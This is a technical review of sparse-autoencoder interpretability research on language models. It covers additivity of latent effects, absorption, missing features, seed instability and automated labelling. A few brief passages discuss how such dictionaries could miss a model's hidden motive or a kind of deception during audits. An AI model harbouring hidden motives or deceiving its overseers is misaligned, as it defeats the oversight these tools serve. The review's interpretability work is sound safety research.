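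The regrouped description adds the relationship between the pieces. The labels for extreme cold and extreme heat could describe two unrelated topics. Placing them at opposite ends of one curve, with other latents in between, gives them an order and a distance, and suggests what an activation between two latents should mean. Researchers can test this by moving an activation along the curve, which should change the model's output gradually from cold to hot, without passing through states that make no sense.

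A shape alone doesn't explain what the network does with it. A network that represents the days of the week as seven points on a circle could rotate them or look up each answer separately. Goodfire acknowledges that finding shapes is only half of the task, and compares them to a program's data structures, which don't determine what operations the program performs. For the days of the week, the operation is rotation, but researchers can establish this only by intervening on the network.

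## Whether the effects of separate features add up

Interventions can also show whether the effects of latents add up. If they do, someone who knows each latent's effect on the output can predict their combined effect by adding, and a list of labels and strengths is enough. Otherwise, a description also has to state how the latents interact. In the earlier calculation, "Texas" and "say a capital" activated "say Austin" only together, so adding their separate effects on it would wrongly predict no joint effect.

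Independent additivity holds automatically for an SAE's reconstructions, but the nonlinear layers that follow can respond to two latents together in ways that their separate effects don't predict. The argument for large dictionaries depends on such interactions being rare or small, while people who want a description to include logic or circuits expect them to be common.

### Removing latents in many combinations

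In *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, Ma, Mei and Sala (2026) measured how much the effect of removing several latents together differs from the sum of their separate effects. They ran a prompt through a language model and picked the 16 most active latents at one layer and one token position. They removed some of these by subtracting each one's strength times its direction from the activation. This left the rest of the activation unchanged, including the part that the SAE fails to reconstruct. They then ran the remaining layers as usual and recorded one number from the output, such as how much higher the model scored a correct next word than an incorrect one.

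Let g(S) be that number when the model keeps the set of latents S. An additive prediction has the form

a(S) = c + the sum of θᵢ over every latent i in S

where c is a constant and θᵢ is the effect of latent i. The additivity residual is the share of the variation in g that the best additive prediction leaves unexplained, with every subset counting equally:

SAR₁ = (the average of (g(S) − a(S))²) / (the variance of g(S))

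A residual of 0 means the effects add perfectly. In a second version, SAR₂, the prediction also includes a number for each pair of latents.

Suppose there are only two latents, A and B. The output is 0 with neither, 1 with either one alone and 3 with both.

| Latents kept | Output | Best additive prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | −0.25 |
| A | 1 | 1.25 |
| B | 1 | 1.25 |
| A and B | 3 | 2.75 |

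The interaction, which is what the pair adds beyond the two separate effects, is 3 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 1. The variance of the four outputs is 1.1875. The best additive prediction gives each latent an effect of 1.5 and misses every output by 0.25, so it leaves 0.0625/1.1875, or about 5 percent, of the variance unexplained. Ma and colleagues prove a general version of this calculation. Each pair adds to the unexplained share the square of its average interaction divided by 16 times the variance, and each group of three adds a similar term with 64 in place of 16.

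The additive prediction leaves only five percent of the variance unexplained, even though the joint effect of 3 is 50 percent larger than the sum of the separate effects, which is 2. It fits well because it gives each latent an effect of 1.5, the average of what the latent adds when the other is absent (1) and when the other is present (2). Someone who tested each latent alone and added the results would predict 2 for the pair, and the average squared error would be 21 percent of the variance. A low residual therefore shows that some set of single effects adds up well, but those may not be the effects a researcher would find by testing latents one at a time.

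### Three models and six tasks

Ma and colleagues applied this to Gemma 3 4B, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B on six simple tasks, including copying a name, making a verb agree with its subject, completing a fact and comparing numbers. Sixteen latents have 65,536 subsets, so they sampled 384 for each prompt, fitted the predictions to 256 and tested them on the other 128.

The typical residual was between 1.5 and 8.2 percent, depending on the model and the task. Sums of single effects also ranked the unseen subsets almost correctly, with an average rank correlation of 0.9782 between predicted and actual outputs, which the researchers call rank fidelity. Adding a number for each pair raised the average to 0.9959 and improved the correlation in all 18 combinations of model and task. The pairs require 120 more numbers, which might have improved the fit simply by making it more flexible, but 120 randomly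 chosen groups of three did worse than the pairs in every case.

These results are fairly encouraging for people who rely on lists, but they don't mean that a reader can safely add effects measured one at a time, since the residuals are about as large as in the two-latent example. Ranking is also easier than predicting whether removing the missing latents would raise or lower the output, which the additive prediction got wrong for 5 to 13 percent of the subsets.

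Ma and colleagues tested whether SAE latents are special in this respect by dividing the same part of each activation into different pieces. With three latents, for example, one could replace each latent's contribution with minus one third of itself plus two thirds of each of the other two. The new pieces have the same total and lie in the same space, but none of them matches a latent. The researchers used random rotations that do this for all 16 latents.

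The latents had a lower residual than the rotated pieces in all 18 comparisons. In Mistral, the gap was large for verb agreement (0.0218 against 0.1196) but tiny for number comparison (0.0646 against 0.0656). Part of the gap may arise because the rotated activations are unusual. In the three-latent example, removing one piece leaves one latent at four thirds of its original strength, and other rotations can push a latent below zero, which never happens in an SAE. A network might respond less regularly to such activations whether or not the latents are meaningful. Still, the consistent advantage suggests that SAEs find directions with effects that are simpler to describe than those of arbitrary directions in the same space.

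### When the sums get worse

The main results come from layers about two thirds or three quarters of the way through each model, where additivity is easier to achieve. If everything after the chosen layer were a linear calculation with an added constant, the residual would be exactly zero for any set of directions. Fewer remaining layers usually bring the model closer to that case. For completing facts in Mistral, the residual was 27 percent at layer 8 and 5.5 percent at layer 24. The residual for rotated pieces fell with depth in most comparisons too, so the improvement is partly due to the shorter remaining calculation and not to better latents. (Llama was an exception on the copying task, with a higher residual at the last layer tested than at the first.)

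The residual also depends on the size of the change. When the researchers removed only half of each latent's contribution, the residual fell in eight of nine cases, as expected of a smooth function, which is nearly linear over small enough changes. The residual grows with the number of latents. In Gemma 3 1B, the residual for number comparison rose from 4.6 percent with 6 latents to 8.7 percent with 20. Templeton and colleagues' dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet had up to about 300 latents active per token, so results for 16 latents may underestimate the residual for a complete list.

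A dictionary that reconstructs activations more accurately doesn't necessarily have more additive effects. Ma and colleagues compared six SAEs trained on the same layer of Gemma 3 1B. An SAE's reconstruction error on a prompt was almost unrelated to how often additive predictions got the direction of a change wrong, with correlations between −0.11 and −0.01 on three tasks. The additivity residual was more strongly correlated with these mistakes, at 0.27 to 0.43. Someone choosing a dictionary to predict the effects of interventions would therefore have to measure additivity separately.

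### Steering with several latents

Researchers often steer a model by adding a latent's direction to the model's activations, and they may want to steer with several latents at once. Ma and colleagues took 16 latents that an earlier study had selected for steering Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU-Pro, a test with up to ten options per question. Each latent came from a different layer. They measured the model's accuracy under 1,024 combinations of these latents, using 1,400 questions from 14 subjects.

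Here, the effects of single features predicted the effects of combinations poorly. The additive prediction left 64 percent of the variation unexplained on combinations it had not been fitted to, and its rank fidelity was 0.5874. Including pairs of features reduced the unexplained share to 39 percent and raised rank fidelity to 0.7790. The additive prediction left 22 percent unexplained for engineering but 92 percent for chemistry, and in 5 of the 14 subjects, including law and physics, adding pairs increased the unexplained share. A pairwise prediction requires fitting 137 numbers, and with only 100 questions per subject, it may have fitted chance patterns in the training combinations.

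These results differ sharply from the earlier ones, but measuring accuracy can make latents appear to interact even when their effects on the score add up. Suppose the correct answer needs 1.5 more points to become the model's first choice, and each of two latents gives it 1 point. Neither latent alone changes the answer, but both together do. The experiment also added directions at 16 layers instead of removing contributions at one, so each latent could change how the model processed those added at later layers. The experiment shows that adding up the effects of single latents can badly mispredict their combined effect in a practical use, but it doesn't show how much of the error comes from interactions inside the network.

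Steering with even one latent has side effects. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) steered two small language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, with latents for known concepts and used probes to see which concepts changed. Each latent changed its own concept but also had significant effects on others. One reason is superposition. As *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) points out, changing one concept affects any others whose directions overlap with it. The side effects could still be additive, in which case someone who knew all of them could calculate the combined effect. But a label such as "tennis" mentions only one effect, so a reader who has only the labels can't calculate it.

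Overlap also causes a problem when a researcher sets concepts to chosen values instead of adding a fixed amount. For example, the direction for "tennis" might be (1, 0, 0) and the direction for "decisive victory" (0.6, 0.8, 0). If the activation starts at zero, setting its component along "tennis" to 3 gives (3, 0, 0), which has a component of 1.8 along "decisive victory". Setting that component to zero requires subtracting 1.8 times the "decisive victory" direction, which leaves (1.92, −1.44, 0) and so reduces the component along "tennis" to 1.92. Reversing the order would leave "tennis" at 3 but "decisive victory" at 1.8.

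*Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (2026) describes this kind of overwriting and removes it by first transforming the directions so that they are at right angles. The steps then give the same result in any order. This guarantee applies to the activation at the point of steering, but not to later layers. According to *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025), removing one direction can change how strongly a model expresses another in later layers, even when the two are at right angles.

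*From Weights to Activations* (2026), a survey of steering, reports that researchers can reliably combine SAE latents if their meanings are distinct, though it finds that SAE steering is generally less effective than simpler methods. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) describes steering models with several latents for one language across several layers, and argues that this works because those latents naturally occur together. If so, success may depend on choosing latents that the model already activates together.

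More latents don't always help, however. *Strengthening Target-Language Features* (2026) found that strengthening more than two or three latents associated with a language made little further difference to accuracy on a multilingual reasoning test. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) found that the harm from additional latents can outweigh the benefit of the highest-ranked ones. Both findings could reflect interactions between latents, but purely additive effects could also produce them if the extra latents are weak or harmful on their own. Testing each extra latent alone would help distinguish these explanations.

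### Adding an adjective to a noun

A list of active latents could also fail to add up before it affects the output. If latents work like a checklist of properties, the latents for "yellow shovel" should include most of those for "shovel", along with some for "yellow". Bolik and colleagues tested this with 200 nouns and up to five adjectives for each, in sentences of the form "This is a yellow shovel." They recorded which latents were active on the noun and counted how many of the plain noun's latents were missing when adjectives were added.

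Adding adjectives typically switched off 20 to 60 percent of the noun's latents. The share grew with the number of adjectives and usually with depth, and the first adjective caused the largest loss. The pattern was similar across eight models, from GPT-2 to Gemma 3 27B. A TopK dictionary can't pass this test because it limits the number of active latents, so every new one displaces an old one. The GPT-2 dictionaries had this limit, but those for Gemma 3 and Mistral 7B did not and still lost many latents.

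SAEs can preserve latents in this way under ideal conditions. Bolik and colleagues built artificial activations by adding known directions that were nearly at right angles, with each feature present 20 percent of the time. They trained SAEs on these activations and compared the latents for two features together with the latents for each feature alone. If the SAE was wide enough, the two sets were nearly the same. So using an SAE doesn't by itself explain the losses in real models. Either real activations aren't simple sums of stable features, or SAEs trained on them divide them less cleanly than SAEs trained on artificial activations do.

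### Why the latents switch off

The network may have already finished using the missing features. Bolik and colleagues applied the same SAE to earlier layers and found that, in the middle layers of Gemma 3 270M, about 60 percent of the lost latents had been active earlier, usually on the noun. In the Gemma models, most of these latents had faded to near their threshold by the time they were lost. In Mistral, nearly all had strongly negative values before the SAE set them to zero. The information may still have contributed to the model's calculation, but this possibility doesn't explain many of the lost latents.

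Absorption, in which a specific latent takes over from a general one, is another possible explanation. The Gemma dictionaries were designed to reduce absorption, yet they lost latents at similar rates to the other dictionaries. This is limited evidence against absorption, because the comparison changed the language model as well as the type of dictionary.

The researchers also tested interference by adding random mixtures of latent directions to the activation for the plain noun. Mixtures with positive strengths switched off similar shares of latents in some early and middle layers of the Gemma models. But they didn't reproduce the increase in losses with depth, and the other models responded differently. Interference probably explains some, but not all, of the losses.

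A simpler possible explanation is that adding "yellow" also changes the word before "shovel" from "a" to an adjective. Latents that respond to the preceding word, or to a noun directly after an article, should then switch off, which would not mean that the model represents the shovel any less. This would fit the finding that the first adjective causes the largest loss. One test would be to replace "a" with "the", which changes the preceding word without adding a property. The count also gives a barely active latent the same weight as the one that best identifies the shovel, so losing half of the latents might mean losing much less than half of what they represent.

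Bolik and colleagues also compared sets of latents with human judgements. People consider a robin a more typical bird than a penguin, for example, but the overlap between a word's latents and those for its category was essentially unrelated to such ratings. The similarity between the original activations was also a poor guide to typicality, and the overlap tended to follow that similarity. The mismatch is therefore mostly between the network and people, and is weak evidence about whether latents combine. Overlap was better at sorting words into broad categories such as birds, where it did about as well as the activations in the Gemma models and somewhat worse in the others.

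### Effects within a list and lists for new phrases

Ma and colleagues found that the effects of removing latents mostly add up. They started from one activation and took its list of latents as given. Bolik and colleagues changed the input and checked whether the list for a whole phrase contains the lists for its parts. They found that these lists don't add up. The two findings are compatible because the first is about the effects of latents and the second is about which latents are listed.

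Suppose the latents for "shovel" are "shovel", "garden tool" and "noun after an article", while those for "yellow shovel" are "shovel", "yellow" and "children's toy". Within either phrase, the effects of removing the separate latents could add up perfectly. But adding "yellow" to the first list doesn't give the second, because the network or the SAE has replaced two of the latents in response to the context.

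A researcher who has already computed the list for a text can therefore make fairly good predictions by adding suitably averaged effects, at least for a limited number of latents in the later layers. Predicting the list for a new text from the lists for its parts is much less reliable. This makes it hard to work out how a model will represent an unfamiliar combination of features by studying each feature separately, though this is less of a problem for a researcher who can run the SAE on the new text.

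### Combinations missing from training

Even running the SAE may not be enough if its training data lacked the combination. Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, using artificial activations made from known features. In the simplest version, the training data contained feature A with feature B, and B with C, but never A with C. They then tested whether a simple classifier could tell from the SAE's latents whether A was strong when it appeared with C.

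If A never appears without B in an SAE's training data, nothing pushes the SAE to separate them. One latent might represent a mixture of the two and still reconstruct the training data well, but that latent no longer fits when A appears with C. The SAEs did poorly on such combinations, and their latents gave the classifier no consistent advantage over the raw activations.

The task was solvable. When the researchers used the true directions and found the strengths by sparse coding instead of with an encoder, the classifier was about 97 percent accurate on the new combinations for every number of features they tried, from 50 to 10,000. They then kept the directions that an SAE had learned and replaced only its encoder with sparse coding. Recovery of the features hardly improved, which shows that the learned directions were the main problem.

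Using sparse coding to learn the directions as well worked better, but only on small problems. With up to 500 features, this method was about 92 percent accurate on new combinations, compared with 83 percent for a linear probe. With 5,000 features, the directions it learned were mostly wrong too, and their typical cosine with the true directions was only about 0.25. More training data helped this method on small problems but did not close the gap for SAEs.

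The result also helps to explain why Bolik and colleagues' artificial test went so well. Their features appeared independently of one another, so the training data contained every pair, including A with C. Peng and colleagues' uniqueness theorem also requires this coverage. Real text doesn't provide it, and some features rarely appear apart.

It is unclear how serious this is for real language models. Barin-Pacela and colleagues also tested eight text-classification tasks on Gemma-2-2B, where learned sparse coding averaged 95.8 percent accuracy, a linear probe 95.6 percent and a TopK SAE 94.6 percent. But these tasks didn't withhold combinations of concepts from training, and the researchers note that no public benchmark does so for concepts in natural language. To build one, researchers could remove every text about yellow shovels from an SAE's training data while keeping texts about other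 yellow things and other shovels. They could then check whether the latents for "yellow" and "shovel" are both active when the phrase appears in a test text.

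## What dictionaries leave out and how they divide it

A dictionary can miss something the network represents because the training data has gaps, because the dictionary is too small, or because the network stores the information in a form that no short sum of latents can match. Whether another dictionary would divide the same activations in the same way is a separate question. Two dictionaries could rebuild every activation perfectly without sharing any latents, and even if all dictionaries had the same latents, they could all miss the same things.

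### What the error costs

The 0.4 that the dictionary missed in the tennis example might have meant nothing. To find out whether an error matters, researchers usually repeat Bricken and colleagues' test of replacing activations with their reconstructions. They measure the damage in next-token loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next, averaged over many tokens. *VASAE* (2026), a paper on naming latents, defines the share of the loss that a dictionary recovers as

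1 − (C_SAE − C) / (C₀ − C)

where C is the model's ordinary loss, C_SAE is its loss with the reconstruction, and C₀ is its loss when zeros replace the activation.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) trained eight dictionaries, with 768 to 98,304 latents, on one layer of GPT-2. As the dictionaries grew, the share recovered rose from 91.5 to 98.0 percent, with most of the gain coming from the first two doublings.

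A score of 98 percent is less complete than it sounds, because the baseline replaces a whole layer with zeros, which ruins the model. Suppose the ordinary loss is 3.0 and zeros raise it to 13.0. A dictionary that recovers 98 percent of that increase leaves the loss at 3.2, so the model typically gives the correct token about 18 percent less probability. Rare failures also barely change the average. If a missing latent raised the loss by 5 on one token in a million, the average would rise by only 0.000005.

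Recent measurements on large public dictionaries have the same limits. *When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026) applied Gemma Scope, a public collection of dictionaries for the Gemma 2 models, to all 42 layers of a 9-billion-parameter model and found high loss recovery on two collections of text. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) points out that differences in which activations the makers of public dictionaries exclude complicate such comparisons. The makers of Gemma Scope and Llama Scope leave out start, end and padding tokens, while the makers of Qwen Scope filter out unusually large activations without specifying the threshold.

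These exclusions can change the results greatly. Suppose 999 activations each have a squared distance of 1 from the average, and one has a squared distance of 10,000. A dictionary that reconstructs the large one perfectly but leaves 30 percent of the variance in the others unexplained would leave only 2.7 percent unexplained overall.

An accurate reconstruction also doesn't show that the dictionary has found what the network learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on language models of up to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random weights. In many settings, the SAEs reconstructed the random copies' activations about as accurately as the trained models'. The latents from the random copies tended to respond to one or a few specific tokens, while those from later layers of the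 trained models responded to a wider range. Some of what a dictionary reconstructs may therefore be structure in the text that even an untrained network passes along.

### Dark matter

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, studied the error, the part of an activation that a dictionary fails to rebuild. They call all of it "dark matter", while Wattenberg and Viégas use the term more narrowly for missed pairs of features. Using public dictionaries for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1, they measured how much of the error a linear function of the activation could predict.

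The toy dictionary shows why this is informative. If all its latents' directions are zero in the third entry, it always rebuilds that entry as 0.5, the value of the constant b_d there, so the error is always the true value minus 0.5. A linear function predicts this error perfectly, and a new latent with direction (0, 0, 1) would remove it from the tennis headline. An error that no linear function predicts must have another source, such as a curve that a few straight directions only approximate.

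The linear function explained between 15 and 72 percent of the variance in the errors, depending on the dictionary. The size of the error was easier to predict, with 70 to 95 percent of its variance explained. The dictionaries make every activation about 10 percent too short, but this alone doesn't explain why the errors are predictable. If it did, the predicted error would point in the same direction as the activation, but the cosine between the two was only about 0.5.

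With the number of active latents held fixed, the predictable part of the error shrank as dictionaries grew. The remaining error stayed roughly constant in the middle layers across dictionaries of very different sizes, but fell somewhat in other layers. Large and small dictionaries made their biggest errors on mostly the same tokens.

Engels and colleagues infer that the predictable part contains more of the features a larger dictionary would learn than the remainder does. To check this, they trained a new SAE on each part. The SAE for the remainder left 59 percent of the variance unexplained, compared with 54 percent for the predictable part, and its latents were about 5 percentage points harder to interpret. These differences are in the expected direction but small. The remainder also affects the model's predictions. When they added either part of the error back to the reconstruction, the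 next-token loss recovered roughly in proportion to that part's size.

Replacing the encoder with a better one, a form of sparse coding, reduced the total unexplained variance by only 3 to 5 percent and left the unpredictable part almost unchanged.

If the trend continues beyond the dictionary sizes people have trained, adding latents will never remove this part of the error, and no dictionary, however large, will suffice for these layers. The remaining error may not contain anything a description should mention. It could be dense activity that resembles noise or structure that is easy to describe in some other way, and the experiments don't distinguish these.

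### Concepts without a latent

Leask and colleagues found that their dictionary of 1,536 latents has one for the phrase "make sure" that their dictionary of 768 lacks. The closest latents in the smaller dictionary have a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with it. On inputs where the "make sure" latent is active, the smaller dictionary's squared error rises from 2.70 to 3.29, while the larger dictionary's rises only from 2.23 to 2.52.

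"Make sure" is a common phrase, and a dictionary of 768 latents for activations of 768 numbers isn't even overcomplete. The example therefore shows what a gap looks like, but not how many remain in a dictionary of millions of latents. The best evidence on that is still Templeton and colleagues' finding that rarer concepts need larger dictionaries. They studied this with groups of concepts such as chemical elements, cities, animals and foods. The SAE in the audit of Claude Haiku 3.5 also lacked a latent for the idea that united the model's habits.

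A larger dictionary might fill any one of these gaps. But if SAEs learn common concepts first, the last latents to appear will represent concepts that are rare in ordinary text, and a hidden motive could easily be one of them.

### Splitting and absorption

Enlarging a dictionary also changes the latents it already had. In feature splitting, several specific latents replace a general one. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a punctuation latent that splits into latents for full stops, commas and question marks. In *A is for Absorption* (2024), Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues found a dictionary with separate latents for words that begin with a small "l" and a capital "L". They don't consider this a serious problem, because both latents are easy to identify.

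Absorption is worse because the general latent remains but has exceptions that its label doesn't mention. Chanin and colleagues studied it using the first letters of words, where the right answer is always clear. In a Gemma Scope dictionary for Gemma-2-2B, they found a latent that anyone reading its examples would label "starts with S". But it isn't active on "short", where a latent for "short", "SHORT" and similar forms is active instead.

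The model can still identify "S" as the first letter of "short". The researchers removed latents one at a time while the model was naming the first letter, and removing the "short" latent reduced its preference for "S" far more than removing any other. When they first took out only the component of the "short" latent along the direction for "starts with S", removing the latent had no significant effect. The network had therefore represented the first letter, and the dictionary had included that information in the latent for "short".

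The sparsity penalty encourages this. Suppose the features "starts with S" and "short" have perpendicular directions s and h, each of length 1. The activation for the word "short" is then s + h.

- With one latent along s and another along h, the dictionary needs both, and their strengths sum to 2.
- If the second latent instead points along (s + h)/√2, the dictionary needs only that latent, at a strength of about 1.41.

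Both reconstructions are perfect, so training favours the second, which activates fewer features. The encoder row for "starts with S" becomes s − h, which gives 1 on other words that start with S and 0 on "short". Chanin and colleagues confirmed the mechanism with four artificial features. An SAE recovered all four when they occurred independently, but it learned the absorbed version when one occurred only alongside another.

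Absorption appeared in every language-model dictionary tested, including hundreds of public ones. It was more common in wider dictionaries and in those with fewer active latents. The measure probably understates the problem, since it counts only cases where the general latent doesn't activate at all and a single other latent accounts for most of the effect.

Because of absorption, a label's absence from a list is weak evidence that the feature is absent. A latent for deception could look reliable on typical examples but fail to activate on one kind of deception that has its own latent. A logical formula such as "starts with S AND NOT 'short'" could correct the label "starts with S", but it would need an exception for every absorbed word. These exceptions would describe how the SAE kept the number of active latents low, not how the network treats the letter S.

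### Moving latents between dictionaries

Leask and colleagues compared dictionaries of different sizes by moving latents from one to another, which they call stitching. They first checked which latents in the larger dictionary had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with some latent in the smaller one. The dictionary of 1,536 latents had 657 with no such match in the dictionary of 768. Adding unmatched latents to the smaller dictionary usually reduced its error, so they contributed information it lacked.

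Adding a latent that had a close match in the smaller dictionary usually increased the error, because the dictionary then represented the same information twice. These latents reduced the error only when they replaced their counterparts. The researchers went from 768 latents to 12,288 in stages by adding the new latents and swapping in the others, and the average error fell as they did so. A larger dictionary therefore covers more information and also divides what the smaller one already covered in a different way.

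Some latents in the larger dictionaries resembled several latents in the smaller ones, as "blue square" would resemble both "blue" and "square", which suggested that they were combinations. To decompose them, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE, a meta-SAE, on the decoder directions of a GPT-2 dictionary with 49,152 latents. The meta-SAE reconstructed each direction from about four of its 2,304 entries. For example, it split a latent for Albert Einstein into entries for scientists, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words starting with a capital E.

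The entries also resembled latents from an ordinary dictionary of similar size, which is good evidence that large dictionaries reuse directions that small ones treat as units. When GPT-4o-mini read the labels of a latent's entries and picked the latent from five options, it was right 73 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for guessing. But the meta-SAE explained only 55 percent of the variance in the directions. The remaining variance may include whatever distinguishes Einstein from other famous German scientists, so the decomposition doesn't show that the Einstein latent is only its parts. The study also covered only two language models and no dictionaries as large as those for Claude 3 Sonnet.

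### Changing only the random seed

Even dictionaries of the same size can differ. Training an SAE starts from random numbers, which depend on a seed the researcher chooses. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, used different seeds to train two SAEs with 32,768 latents each on the same layer of a small language model, Pythia 160M, with the same data in the same order. They paired the latents of one dictionary with those of the other, once by encoder vectors and once by decoder vectors, making the pairs as similar as possible overall. A latent counted as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each case.

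Only 42 percent of the latents were shared. For dictionaries of 131,000 latents trained on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30 percent. Training more dictionaries slowly reduced the share of latents that appeared in only one, but with nine seeds for the small model it was still about 35 percent. Many of these latents had good labels, including one for abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, so they weren't all failed attempts to capture something else.

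Agreement across seeds depends on the kind of SAE. SAEs with a ReLU and a sparsity penalty agreed more than TopK SAEs, and earlier studies of smaller ReLU dictionaries had found that over 90 percent of latents recurred. Agreement also rose with longer training and fell with larger dictionaries. Public dictionaries can give a misleading impression of this agreement, because Gemma Scope's developers told Paulo and Belrose that every SAE in the collection started from the same seed.

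These figures seem to conflict with Peng and colleagues' finding that most latents in small dictionaries recur in larger ones. The results may differ mostly because the studies count different latents, since small dictionaries should contain the most common features. In Paulo and Belrose's dictionaries, the most frequently active latents recurred with every seed and the rarest usually recurred with none, although there were many exceptions in between. If this pattern is general, dictionaries share a core of common features but differ in their rarer latents, which are the main reason for building a large dictionary.

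### A partly chosen vocabulary

If the latents depend on the dictionary's size and seed, the vocabulary for describing a network is partly the researcher's choice. Leask and colleagues recommend trying several sizes and using whichever suits the task. This is sensible for building a classifier, but it complicates any claim that a description says more than a network's labelled features. A sentence that mentions "make sure" goes beyond the labels of the 768-latent dictionary but not those of the 1,536-latent one. A researcher who wants to show that free text expresses something labels can't should compare it with dictionaries of several sizes and seeds.

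Defenders of dictionaries can reply that different vocabularies often describe the same thing, just as a map of counties and a map of postal districts can both be accurate. The strongest evidence for this comes from *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, in which Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 with different seeds. On average, a latent reappeared in about 75 percent of the other dictionaries. Most latents recurred almost every time, and a smaller group almost never did.

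The unstable latents had little effect on the model. Gerasimov and colleagues removed four unstable latents for every stable one, because unstable latents are active less often, and the stable ones still mattered far more for both reconstruction and next-token loss. The labels of unstable latents also tended to describe superficial patterns. The word "substring" appeared in 39 percent of these labels, compared with 11 percent of the labels for stable latents.

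The unstable latents also covered much the same region of activation space with every seed. In a four-dimensional space, for example, one dictionary might have a latent along each axis, and another might have latents along (½, ½, ½, ½), (½, ½, −½, −½), (½, −½, ½, −½) and (½, −½, −½, ½). No latent in the second has a cosine above 0.5 with any in the first, so none would count as a match, yet both sets span the whole space.

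This makes the two dictionaries equivalent for reconstruction but not for description. The first dictionary describes the point (1, 0, 0, 0) with one latent at strength 1. The second needs all four of its latents at strength ½, and their labels might seem unrelated to the input. The region in GPT-2 is also large. The unstable latents' directions had an effective dimension of about 60 percent of the space, so agreeing on the region is much weaker than agreeing on the latents.

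The reply works best when each vocabulary translates easily into the other, as "red square" does into "red" and "square". It doesn't help when the information is entirely missing from one dictionary, or when absorption has left an exception that isn't reflected in the label. Statements that count latents are also unreliable. "The model has three latents for deception" could be true of one training run and false of the next, while "the model represents deception" might be true of both.

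### Nested dictionaries and other remedies

Researchers have changed how they train SAEs to reduce these problems. Bussmann and colleagues developed the Matryoshka SAE, which they named after Russian nesting dolls. It contains several dictionaries, each made up of the first m latents of the whole, and training requires every one of them to rebuild the activation without help from later latents:

L = the sum of ‖x − x̂_m‖² over all the sizes m

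Here x̂_m is the reconstruction from the first m latents. The full loss also has a small term that prevents dead latents. In the main experiment, the sizes ran from 2,048 to 65,536 in five steps.

The example of "short" shows how this discourages absorption. Suppose the smallest dictionary has room for "starts with S" but not for "short". When the activation is s + h, its squared error is 1 if the "starts with S" latent is active at strength 1, and 2 if the latent is silent. The full dictionary can reach zero error either way, so the absorbed solution now has a higher total loss.

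Bussmann and colleagues tested a Matryoshka SAE on Gemma-2-2B with an average of 40 active latents. On the first-letter test, its absorption rate was 0.05, compared with 0.49 for an otherwise similar SAE. It needed one latent per letter on average, and the other SAE needed three. In a small model trained on children's stories, an ordinary SAE's latent for female words stopped responding to "Lily" once the dictionary was large enough to give that name its own latent. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents also had a specific latent for "Lily", but kept a general latent that still responded to the name.

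The drawbacks were modest. The Matryoshka SAE explained 70 percent of the variance instead of 72 and took about 50 percent longer to train. When more latents were active, its effect on next-token loss was comparable to that of ordinary SAEs. Its scores on most tests held steady or improved as the dictionary grew, while those of other designs often got worse. Absorption therefore looks like a consequence of how people train SAEs, which is encouraging for efforts to describe networks with labels.

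Much of this evidence concerns spelling, and other concepts may behave differently. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) extends the first-letter test to families of related concepts, while *Tree SAE* (2026), which learns hierarchies of latents, still measures absorption with first letters.

*Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that nesting keeps the early latents general but doesn't guarantee the same latents in every training run or at every level of sparsity. To reduce the variation between runs, Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the latents from several runs, removed near-duplicates and started a new SAE from the ones most likely to recur. After brief further training, the new dictionary explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary one. Some of its latents became less reproducible during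 that training, which suggests that directions that vary from run to run are still useful for reconstruction.

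## Whether a label says what its feature does

When latents labelled "yellow" and "shovel" are both active, a researcher might report that the model represents a yellow shovel. If the second latent responds to any garden tool, the report is wrong, however well the two latents combine. The chance of a mistake also grows with the number of labels. If each label had an 80 percent chance of being right, independently of the others, a formula with four labels would have only a 41 percent chance of having them all right. Similarly, a wrong label on one node of an attribution graph can mislead readers even if every arrow is correct.

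A label can be wrong about when a latent is active or about what the latent does to the model's output. According to the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), strengthening or suppressing a feature should change the behaviour associated with the concept researchers claim it represents. But most scores for labels test only when the latent is active.

### How a language model writes and scores a label

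In 2022, Hernandez and colleagues introduced MILAN, which writes free-text captions for neurons in image networks. In 2023, Bills and colleagues had GPT-4 label the neurons of GPT-2 XL and score the labels. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues adapted this procedure to SAEs and made it much cheaper in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024).

In one study, researchers ran 10 million tokens of text through a model and recorded where each feature was active. For each feature, they selected 40 excerpts of 32 tokens, marked the tokens where it was active, and gave Llama 3.1 70B the excerpts and the strength of each activation. Llama wrote a short label for the feature. One feature was active in phrases such as "were forced to retreat" and "want to quickly circle back", and its label described words for movement or change, often a return or reversal. Labelling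 a million features this way would cost about $200.

The choice of excerpts affects the label. When Paulo and colleagues used only the excerpts with the strongest activations, they got concise labels that often failed to cover weaker activations. Sampling from the whole range gave better coverage but sometimes produced labels too broad to be informative. In a dictionary of 131,000 latents for Gemma 2 9B, about 15 percent provided no excerpts because they were never active in the 10 million tokens.

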